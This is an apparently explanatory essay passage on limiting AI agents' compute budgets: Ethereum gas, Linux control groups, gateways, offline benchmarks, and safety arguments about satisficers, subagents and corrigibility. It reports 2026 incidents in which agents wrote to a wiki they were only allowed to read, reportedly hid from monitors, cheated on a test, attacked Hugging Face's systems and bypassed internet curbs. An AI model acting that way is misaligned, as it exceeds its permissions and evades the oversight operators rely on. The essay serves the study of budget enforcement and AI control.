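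Small overruns add up across a tree. If each of the 64 agents at the bottom of the million-token tree exceeded its 8,000 tokens by the same proportion as the model exceeded its limit of 50, each would use 13,760 tokens and the tree would go over by about 369,000. Stated budgets are still useful alongside enforced ones, because an agent that has been told its budget can report what it has found when it is nearly out of tokens, before the software cuts it off.

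### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs, has applied the conservation rule since 2015. Thousands of computers repeat the work of every program, so a single endless loop could stall them all. Each instruction therefore uses units of *gas*, such as 3 for an addition and 20,000 or more for permanently storing a new value. Whoever submits a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for all of it in advance. Ethereum deducts gas before each instruction and refunds what is left at the end, which is the same cycle of reservation, settlement and return.

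A program can call other programs and pass them part of its gas. Since 2016, it can pass on at most 63/64 of what it has left. If program A has 640,000 gas when it calls B, it can pass on at most 630,000, ignoring the fee for the call itself.

1. A passes 630,000 to B and keeps 10,000.
2. B uses 182,000, which leaves 448,000. It calls C, passes on 441,000 and keeps 7,000.
3. C uses 41,000 and returns 400,000, so B has 407,000.
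4. B uses another 7,000 and returns 400,000 to A, which now has 410,000.

The two called programs used 230,000 gas between them, and A's balance fell by that amount. If C had gone into an endless loop, it would have used up its 441,000 and stopped. Ethereum would have reversed any changes C had made, and B could have continued with its 7,000. The fraction that each caller keeps also limits how deeply calls can nest, since at most about a fifth of the original gas remains after 100 nested calls.

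Gas works well partly because Ethereum's situation is simpler than an agent's. A transaction runs one instruction at a time, and the caller waits for the program it calls, so two programs never draw on the same balance at once. Each instruction's price is also known before it runs, but nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be.

Even so, the price of each operation has to reflect the resources it uses. In 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with an instruction that cost only 20 gas but made every computer on the network read from its disk. Every transaction stayed within its gas limit, but processing slowed badly, so Ethereum's developers raised the price to 700 gas.

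Gas also covers only what runs on Ethereum. Services called rollups process transactions on their own computers and post the results to Ethereum. Some attach a short mathematical proof that the results are correct, and checking the proof takes roughly the same amount of gas however many transactions it covers. Ethereum's developers welcome this because gas is meant to protect the computers that run Ethereum, and work done elsewhere doesn't burden them.

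### Everything has to pass through the meter

If an agent's compute budget is meant to limit all the work done for a task, computation outside the metered model is a gap in that limit. The conservation proof adds up recorded compute, so c_A must include everything each agent uses for the proof to show that the tree stays within budget.

Zhu and Wang state this as an assumption called *complete mediation*. An agent must have no credentials or route that would let it reach a protected service without going through the gateway that checks its budget. A subagent that finds another access key in a file and calls a model directly breaks the assumption. An unmetered program also breaks it. If one of the agents with 8,000 tokens starts a small model on the sandbox's graphics processor and leaves it running for a day, the ledger for the million-token tree will still balance because it doesn't count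 that computation.

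## Why a limited agent might use uncounted computation

The gaps in a budget matter only if agents use them. Writers on AI safety have argued since at least 2011 that a capable agent might do so deliberately, because a limit on its own activity doesn't necessarily restrict what it builds or hires. Most of them were discussing hypothetical systems, and how to limit effort or side effects or ensure shutdown rather than how to budget compute, so their arguments need some adapting.

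### Satisficers and maximisers

A *maximiser* always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a target. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that scores one point per paperclip and has a target of nine. It would accept a 90 percent chance of making ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't need to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

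Armstrong's worry is that it could also reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. For any utility U,

E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if the agent only satisfices U)

because the maximiser always makes the best decision by this standard, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the target.

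The inequality shows that a maximiser would do at least as well, but it doesn't show that a satisficer would choose to become one. Several commenters objected that a satisficer with a good enough plan has no reason to prefer a better one. Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case where a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

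In most situations, then, the satisficer is indifferent, but this is still a problem for anyone relying on it to stay limited, because its target sets a minimum for results and no maximum for effort. One commenter thought the more likely danger was that the satisficer would build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper might keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its target.

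### Limited tasks and unlimited helpers

*Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI safety reference website Arbital, defines a type of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities) that carries out orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The running example is an AGI asked to paint cars pink. Another Arbital page, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, points out that "just" painting the cars has to exclude building another AI that paints them and then keeps going.

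An agent's effort is hard to limit because building a helper may take very little effort. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore proposes that creating a second AGI that tries as hard as it can should not count as mild, however little work the first AGI does, though creating one that is equally mild could. This resembles the rule for shared budgets, under which computation used by subagents counts against the parent's budget.

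Arbital's *Other-izing* calls a limited agent *reflectively consistent* if it can approve of building another agent limited in the same way, and *reflectively stable* if it would not also approve of building an unlimited one. Satisficers are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, and the page describes finding a workable design that is both as an open problem.

One partial answer is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, for example, the top 1 percent of options instead of aiming for the best. This makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it was to begin with. If an agent would ordinarily build a powerful new optimiser one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. But this gives no protection against ordinary delegation. If a typical agent starts a long program one time in five, the quantilizer could start one every time.

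### Armstrong's two robots

A limit can be precise and still miss a helper if its definition refers only to the agent. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, demonstrates this with a robot on a grid. The robot earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. It also pays a penalty for gaining power, which the example measures by how quickly the robot itself could reach a red button. With a discount of 0.9 per move (a figure chosen here for illustration), a robot that starts eight moves from the red button and is now d moves away pays

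max(0, 0.9ᵈ − 0.9⁸),

multiplied by some weight. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one. There d is 1 and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, so if the weight is large the robot has to take a long detour.

The robot can avoid the detour by building a second robot from nearby parts and programming it to take the short route. The first robot stays eight moves from the red button and incurs no penalty.

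The trick works only if the second robot would not obey an order to step on the red button. Otherwise, the first robot could get the button pressed at once, and the penalty would come back. The first robot therefore has to give up some control over its helper. A budget on one model's tokens is easier to get around, because it doesn't count a subagent's tokens even if the subagent obeys perfectly.

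Armstrong considers including the helper's power in the penalty, but that would first require defining what counts as a helper. The robot could roll a boulder onto the blue button to press it, and a boulder has no choices to assess. Similarly, the prime sieve from earlier does hundreds of millions of steps of work for the agent but isn't an agent in any useful sense.

### Limits that have to carry over

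In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They formally require such an agent to preserve its makers' ability to do so even as it creates new subsystems, and to build other agents only if those are corrigible too.

They then show how a plausible design fails the requirement. The agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then its goal is to shut down safely. The designers add a compensating bonus that makes both situations worth the same to the agent, so that it has no reason to prevent or cause the button press. If a plan is worth v_N when nobody presses the button and v_S when somebody does, the bonus is v_N − v_S.

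Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the button would reduce ordinary performance by 0.1 points.

| Plan | Button not pressed (v_N) | Button pressed (v_S) | Bonus | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Machinery obeys the button | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

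The agent prefers machinery that ignores the button, because the bonus cancels the thousand-point loss. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has this preference no matter how small the saving or how large the harm, so it would not use even a moment of computing time to make its subsystems respond to the button.

The theorem is about one formula, and nobody has shown that a trained language model maximises anything like it. The risk for budgets, by analogy, is that an agent can respect a limit perfectly in its own behaviour and still have no reason to apply it to what it creates.

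Soares and colleagues also don't expect much from adding explicit penalties, such as a penalty for constructing agents without shutdown buttons. An agent that still gains from the forbidden result has a reason to look for methods that the wording of the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to seek that result.

### The argument applied to a compute budget

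Put together and adapted to a budget on one model's tokens, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to do best at its task.
2. More computation than the budget allows would improve its chances.
3. It can start some of that computation at little cost in counted tokens.
4. It can tell that the meter doesn't count the rest.
5. It gives no weight to the purpose of the limit.

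If all five premises hold, the agent will use uncounted computation whenever the gain is worth the few tokens needed to start it. The earlier sections give plenty of evidence that large computations can be started with few tokens, but the other premises are less certain.

More computation doesn't always help. Arbital's *Limited AGI* calls greater cognitive power "instrumentally convergent", meaning useful for almost any goal, and that seems right as a general tendency. But in Tran and Kiela's experiments, accuracy hardly rose beyond 2,000 thinking tokens, and Claude Code fixed fewer bugs on one benchmark when it used subagents. The claim that more computation helps is most convincing when a program can check each attempt, as in the search for a software flaw.

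An agent could quite easily notice that its budget doesn't count some computation. For example, a model that runs a ten-minute program can see that Anthropic's countdown has barely moved. Current models may not reason about this, though, since they respond unreliably to stated costs and budgets.

If the operator set the budget to save money, an agent that respected that purpose would run the program, since five cents of processor time can replace many dollars of tokens. Respecting the purpose means leaving the program alone only if the limit is meant to restrict capability. The model can't tell from a bare number in the prompt which purpose the operator had in mind.

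An agent could instead ask its user for permission. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* includes a requirement that the system check with its user before it acquires any new resources. A commenter on that page argues that agents could learn most such restraints in the ordinary way, from people rejecting plans with large side effects. The reply is that success on small examples may not carry over to the situations that matter, because tests usually resemble the training. Both sides treat the question as partly empirical.

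### Delegation without a motive

The argument may also be unnecessary, because training can produce the same behaviour in a model that has no view about its budget. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Suppose a model writes a program in 10 percent of its attempts at a certain kind of problem, and succeeds 60 percent of the time when it does and 30 percent when it doesn't. In a simple version of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each approach by its success rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100 percent. The odds of writing a program then double every round, from 1 to 9 at the start to 1,024 to 9 after ten rounds, when the model writes a program in 99 percent of its attempts.

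A token limit during training would strengthen the effect because long prose answers would run out of tokens and fail. The trained model would seem to be avoiding the limit, although it had only learned which approach tends to work.

A search can also find outside resources when no agent is involved. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One evolved design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm kept this design because using those signals scored well.

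Whether the agent has a motive for using uncounted computation doesn't change the total amount of computation, but it does affect what happens when someone closes the gap in the metering. If the operator began to count processor time, a model that runs programs out of habit would probably carry on as before and run out of budget sooner, while a model that was exploiting the gap would cut back or look for another one. An experiment could vary whether the meter counts processor time, tell the model which rule applies, and compare how much it delegates under each.

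### Cases from 2026

In several recorded cases from 2026, agents used work done outside their own runs. None of these cases shows an agent trying to escape a compute budget.

The best documented case took place on a little-used German-language wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts there by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web. They were supposed to read websites without writing to them, but they used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results.

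According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, many of the tasks had five questions, and many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could answer those immediately. If, to use invented figures, researching a question takes 20,000 tokens and copying an answer takes 500, an agent that finds all five answers uses 2,500 tokens instead of 100,000. A budget on each run would correctly count the 2,500 tokens but miss the earlier work that produced the answers. The wiki had become a store of results prepared for the task, and this is the kind of past work that most clearly ought to count.

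According to Willison's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they persisted by creating backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from one brief return in July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that researchers later found more sites that agents had used in similar ways.

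Von Arx and colleagues think the agents communicated mainly to succeed at their task. The researchers are cautious about motive because they could read only the posts, not the models' private reasoning, and they don't know whether the agents were in training or being tested. Willison infers from the messages that the agents left each other answers to finish within the time limit. He also guesses that training itself might have taught later agents where to look, which would fit the account of delegation without a motive.

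Accounts differ on whether the agents tried to hide. Mynavi News reports that the posts gave no confirmed sign of malice or intent to conceal, while Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents shared tips for hiding from human monitors. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the system failed to follow human intentions. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to evading a budget, because a time limit is a kind of budget. But the agents gained finished answers and don't appear to have sought more computation for its own sake. Sharing answers probably reduced the total computation needed across all the runs.

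The July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved a different group of OpenAI's agents. They were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that they used an unapproved message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. Each agent could draw on the others' work. The agents also operated on Hugging Face's own systems, where the company reconstructed roughly 17,600 of their actions, according to the law firm Steptoe. That figure doesn't measure how much computation the actions required, but Hugging Face's machines did some of the work.

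Nolan writes that the agents used the message board to coordinate how to cheat on the test, and then how to attack Hugging Face's systems. On his account, the outside machines were a means to a better score. Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation of the agents' behaviour, says that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and focused mostly on the week from July 7 to July 13. Nolan quotes outside critics who considered this too little time and access for a properly independent inquiry.

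Steptoe also describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files in a public code repository for later agents to use. If each run had its own limit, a later run's limit would not have counted the work that went into those files.

In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The chatbot's operator supplied the inference, so a count of the agent's own tokens would have included at most the question and the reply. The query doesn't show that the agent was short of computation or wanted more. An agent stuck on a problem may ask a chatbot simply because it is likely to get an answer.

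## Limiting the whole computing environment

An operator can give an agent a fixed machine for a fixed time instead of counting tokens. The agent can then divide the machine between language models and other programs in any way. The operator has to limit the total processor time and memory of the agent's programs, the number of graphics processors they can use, the running time, and the machine's network access.

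### Control groups

Limiting each running program, or process, isn't enough, because an agent can start more processes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes coding agents that ran under a memory limit of about 5.7 GiB per process. The limit applied separately to every process an agent started, so twelve of them could together exceed the machine's 64 GiB. The researchers only wanted to stop the occasional runaway program, and the limit is adequate for that. A per-process limit on processor time has the same weakness. If each process may use ten minutes, a script that starts a new process every nine minutes can compute indefinitely.

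Linux, the operating system in most sandboxes, has a feature called control groups that closes this gap. The operator puts the agent's software in a group, and every process it starts joins the same group, as do the processes those start. The operating system adds up what the whole group uses and applies the limits to the total. The main settings are:

- *memory.max*, a hard limit on the group's combined memory. If the group reaches it and the system can't free any memory, the system kills a process.
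- *cpu.max*, the processor time the group may use in each short period. An allowance of 400 milliseconds in every 100 amounts to four cores.
- *cgroup.freeze* and *cgroup.kill*, which pause or end every process in the group. As Zheng and colleagues note, the kill command also deals with processes that are starting others at that moment. A script that ended processes one at a time could miss those.

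The cpu.max setting limits the rate at which a control group uses processor time, so it bounds the total only if the run's duration is also limited. Linux also tracks each group's total processor time, so a supervising program can read that total and kill the group after, for example, four processor-hours.

A control group covers only processes descended from the agent. If the agent can ask a service outside the group, such as a container launcher, to start a program, the new program descends from that service and escapes the limit. The operator has to block such requests. Control groups also have no standard setting for a share of a graphics processor's computing time, so operators usually limit how many graphics processors the agent can access.

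A hard memory limit is difficult to set for an agent because its memory use is low most of the time, with brief peaks. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a limit set at the peak leaves over 90 percent of the memory idle. A lower limit can kill the agent in the middle of a test and destroy its progress.

### Rate times time

Suppose the machine's processors can perform at most R₁, R₂, … operations a second, and the machine runs for T seconds with no network. Every operation during the run happens on one of those processors, so

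total computation ≤ (R₁ + R₂ + …) × T = R × T.

Scripts and subagents can only divide this total among themselves. The earlier inequality, T₁ ≤ pT, was weak because an agent could raise p by starting more subagents on a provider's machines, but here the hardware fixes the number of processors. In the accounting identity, R × T covers the model, its code and its subagents together, and outside services contribute zero because there is no network.

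The table covers a server with eight graphics processors and 64 ordinary cores, running for one hour. It uses the rates assumed earlier of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each graphics processor and 10¹⁰ for each core.

| Part | Operations per second | Operations in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 graphics processors | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.88 × 10¹⁹ |
| 64 cores | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Whole server | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.88 × 10¹⁹ |

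A model with 100 billion active parameters does this much arithmetic to process 144 million tokens. If the agent started a thousand subagents on that model, they could process at most 144,000 tokens each on average.

The bound is a strict ceiling only if R is the highest rate the hardware can reach. The 10¹⁵ figure is close to Nvidia's rating for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. The rating for 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high, and using it would double the bound. Even if the cores ran ten times as fast as assumed, they would contribute less than a thousandth of the total.

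Actual use usually falls far below the ceiling. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia L4 GPUs for twelve hours and measured about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million tokens in all. Nvidia rates each chip at about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so the ceiling for the whole run was 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough for about 380 million tokens from that model. The run produced about a twentieth of that, probably because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

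The container behind Anthropic's code execution tool has a single core, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk, no internet access and only the libraries that Anthropic has already installed. The model that writes the code runs elsewhere, so R × T for the container covers only the code's execution.

### ARC Prize's offline competitions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions on puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, evaluates entries in a fully closed environment. Entrants submit their software to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs it on hidden puzzles. The 2026 rules allow no internet access during the evaluation, so entrants can't use hosted models such as GPT and Claude. Prize-winners also have to publish their code.

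The competition has two tracks with different machines, according to entrants.

| Track | Task | Hardware | Time for all hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it | Four L4s, 24 GB each | 12 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out and win unfamiliar games without instructions | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 9 hours |

Nguyen and Trinh give the figures for ARC-AGI-2, and Banwait (2026) gives those for ARC-AGI-3 in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. ARC Prize's starter kit for ARC-AGI-3 also offers less powerful machines, including one with no graphics processor.

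These limits apply to the whole set of tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 240 hidden tasks, so twelve hours allows three minutes per task on average, but an entrant's software could spend an hour on a single task. The organiser would have to run each task separately to enforce a strict per-task budget.

Entrants divide the allowed machine time in different ways. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an entry in which a language model first writes programs for at most 60 percent of the twelve hours. A genetic search then uses the remaining time to modify those programs and keep the ones that fit the examples best. The model has its own time limit so that slow conversations can't use up the time reserved for the search.

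A model call also takes up time that the entrant's other programs could have used. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle*, a guide to running a 120-billion-parameter model on the ARC-AGI-3 machine, advises calling the model only when needed because it is slow there. Moving work from the model into a program helps only if the program is more efficient, since both use the same hours.

### The same machine, twice the score

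The bound limits the agent's operations but not what it achieves with them. For example, the limits for ARC-AGI-2 were the same in 2025 and 2026. On one of the two hidden sets of tasks, a model released by NVARC, the team with the best reported score in 2025, averages 28.96 percent, while Nguyen and Trinh's best system scored 56.67 percent.

Nguyen and Trinh improved their score partly by using the machine better. With a 27-billion-parameter model, they raised it from 26.81 to 44.03. They attribute most of that gain to how they ran the model, such as giving every puzzle one long attempt before any puzzle got a second. Their best system used a different model with 125 billion parameters. They removed some of its components, which freed enough memory to work on more puzzles at once.

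The rest came from computation before the run. Entrants can bring trained models, stored data and any program they can legally publish, and the time limit covers only the evaluation. The two largest models in the paper already existed, and training them surely took far more than 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Preparation doesn't always help, though. Nguyen and Trinh ran 14 processor workers for almost 56 hours to build a collection of artificial puzzles, but models trained on it did no better than one trained on real puzzles.

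Because the puzzles are secret, an entrant can prepare for grid puzzles in general but can't store the answers to these particular ones, much as advice in complexity theory can't depend on the particular input. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) mentions an ARC-AGI-3 entry that combines a search program with a store of games solved in advance. The paper reports that the entry scored 0.30 on the 55 hidden games and interprets this as 30 percent. A score of 30 percent is hard to reconcile with Banwait's figures, in which the winner of the first milestone prize, at the end of June, scored 1.21 out of 100. The entry may have scored 0.30 out of 100 instead.

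An efficient program can also do far more per operation than a model. Banwait's ARC-AGI-3 agent uses a conventional program to turn each frame of a game into a short description of the objects and how they relate. The program takes 35 milliseconds on one core, or about 3.5 × 10⁸ operations at the assumed rate. The agent's model has 6 billion active parameters, so it does about 34 times as much arithmetic to process one token. The description is about 370 tokens long, while a listing of every cell would be roughly 3,500, so the program saves the model around 100,000 times as much arithmetic per frame as the program itself uses.

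The program's description is also more informative than a plain listing. Banwait used an answer key written in advance to score several ways of presenting a game, and the program's description earned 25 of 28 points while the plain listing earned 3. On 23 other games, the program still reconstructed the grid perfectly, but its guesses about the objects' purposes were right only 6 to 50 percent of the time.

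The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a conventional program won the original 2020 competition, solving about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The research institute Epoch AI uses a partly closed design for a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours of working time.

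The agent works in a container without network access. The container has Lean, Python, the algebra system SageMath and the source text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The agent can also start subagents. The language model runs on its developer's servers, and the software around the agent handles requests to it. These requests are metered and are the only exception to the container's isolation.

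Computation by the tools doesn't appear to count towards the $300. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, states that "Spend is metered at each model's standard API prices", and Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated costs from token counts. The agent is built on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Setting Limits* states that Inspect computes cost from tokens and checks the limit only when the agent calls a model. A SageMath search that runs all night would therefore add only the cost of the tokens the model uses to write the program and read its output. Inspect adds up token costs over the whole attempt, so subagents' tokens should count too.

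Only the container's hardware and the 72 hours limit such a search. The paper's description of the agent omits the hardware, so R is unknown. At the assumed rate, one core could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations in 72 hours, as many as the 100-billion-parameter model performs for 13,000 tokens. Those 72 hours would cost $3.60 at Anthropic's container price. The omission therefore makes little difference to a comparison of the models' costs.

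It could still matter for a conjecture that a long search might settle. The two attempts that succeeded within the budget spent about $15 an hour, and at that rate $300 lasts around 20 hours. An agent could use the remaining 52 hours of its time allowance to run programs at almost no charge.

R × T holds only if T is clock time, and even the 72 hours may not be a firm limit on clock time. Inspect's working time excludes periods when the agent is waiting, for instance for a connection to a busy model, so the time a program spends running in the background during such a wait isn't counted. AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit and advises setting a clock limit as well, but Epoch's rules don't mention one.

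The dollar limit also failed in practice. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch metered a pre-release version at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof that had cost $405, which left Astra with 2 of the 68 conjectures solved, while four other models solved none. The corrected costs don't reveal how Astra would have behaved with the right prices, because the agent's budget display still showed about $140 remaining when it had spent $300. The wrong prices wouldn't have changed a limit on hardware and time.

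The $300 limit affected the score. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), after further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra had solved a total of five conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The container keeps out solutions published on the internet, but a later model may have learned them in training. By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. To address this, Epoch leaves out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compares all the models on the rest.

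### Gateways

An agent that needs some outside services can reach them through a gateway, a program that handles every request leaving the machine. The gateway accepts requests only to listed services and adds the access key itself, so the agent never holds the key. If the gateway also reserves the most a call could use before forwarding it, the earlier rules for a shared budget apply.

A spending limit enforced at a gateway doesn't stop the machine the agent runs on. Lens' *Spending limits* describes a product in which an agent that reaches its limit gets errors from the gateway while its sandbox keeps running. Lens presents this as an advantage, because the agent can resume where it left off if someone raises the limit, but any program already running in the sandbox also continues. Lens' *Spending Controls* adds that infrastructure costs don't count towards the limit. To limit all the computation,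 an operator would need a control group and a time limit as well as the gateway.

With listed services, the bound becomes

total computation ≤ R × T + q₁C₁ + q₂C₂ + …

where qᵢ is the number of calls to service i and Cᵢ is the most computation one call can use. A hosted model has a finite C because its provider limits the length of each request and reply. If $300 went entirely on fresh input to Claude Opus 5.5, it would buy 75 million tokens. At the assumed 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, this comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about half of what the eight-processor server could do in its hour. (Stored input is cheaper still, but the model reuses most of the processing.)

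For a search engine or an optimisation service, C is usually unknown, so the total has no known ceiling. A listed service may also pass work on to an unlisted one. Restricting the agent to reading web pages doesn't solve this, because opening a page can start a computation on the site's server. The restriction can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents posted on a wiki although they were only supposed to read.

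### The price of closure

Without a network, an agent can't do tasks such as reporting today's news or booking a flight. The security audit described at the start would fail partway through, because npm audit has to contact an online registry. Most of the strongest models are also unavailable, since their developers don't release the parameters.

Much of the gap between offline and online scores on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the games and the scoring rather than from this last restriction. Banwait lists the best offline score as 16.53 out of 100, and scores of up to 100 for systems that used hosted models without a time limit. The online systems' developers reported those scores themselves, on public games. Banwait's own offline agent averaged 59.4 percent on the public games in a single run, though that average was calculated differently.

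The time limit also matters because nine hours for 55 games allows about ten minutes each, unless the agent plays several at once. The agents with the per-process memory limit used a hosted model, and their median playthrough of an ARC-AGI-3 game took almost four and a half hours.

ARC-AGI-2 allows a fairer comparison, because ARC Prize tested Nguyen and Trinh's 27-billion-parameter model on the same hidden tasks without the twelve-hour limit. The model scored 42.36 percent in that test, and their system scored 44.03 percent within the limit. For that model, careful engineering made up for the time limit, although Nguyen and Trinh had also given it some extra training.

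An operator can sometimes copy an outside service into the closed machine, as Epoch did with its library of papers. On a related set of conjectures, agents did no better with the library than without it, so replacing live search with a fixed copy may not hurt results much in mathematics. The vulnerability database would be harder to replace because a copy starts to go out of date immediately. A copied service also runs on the operator's own processors, so R × T already includes its computation. If the operator can't copy a service, someone has to estimate how much computation each call uses or leave that service out of the bound.
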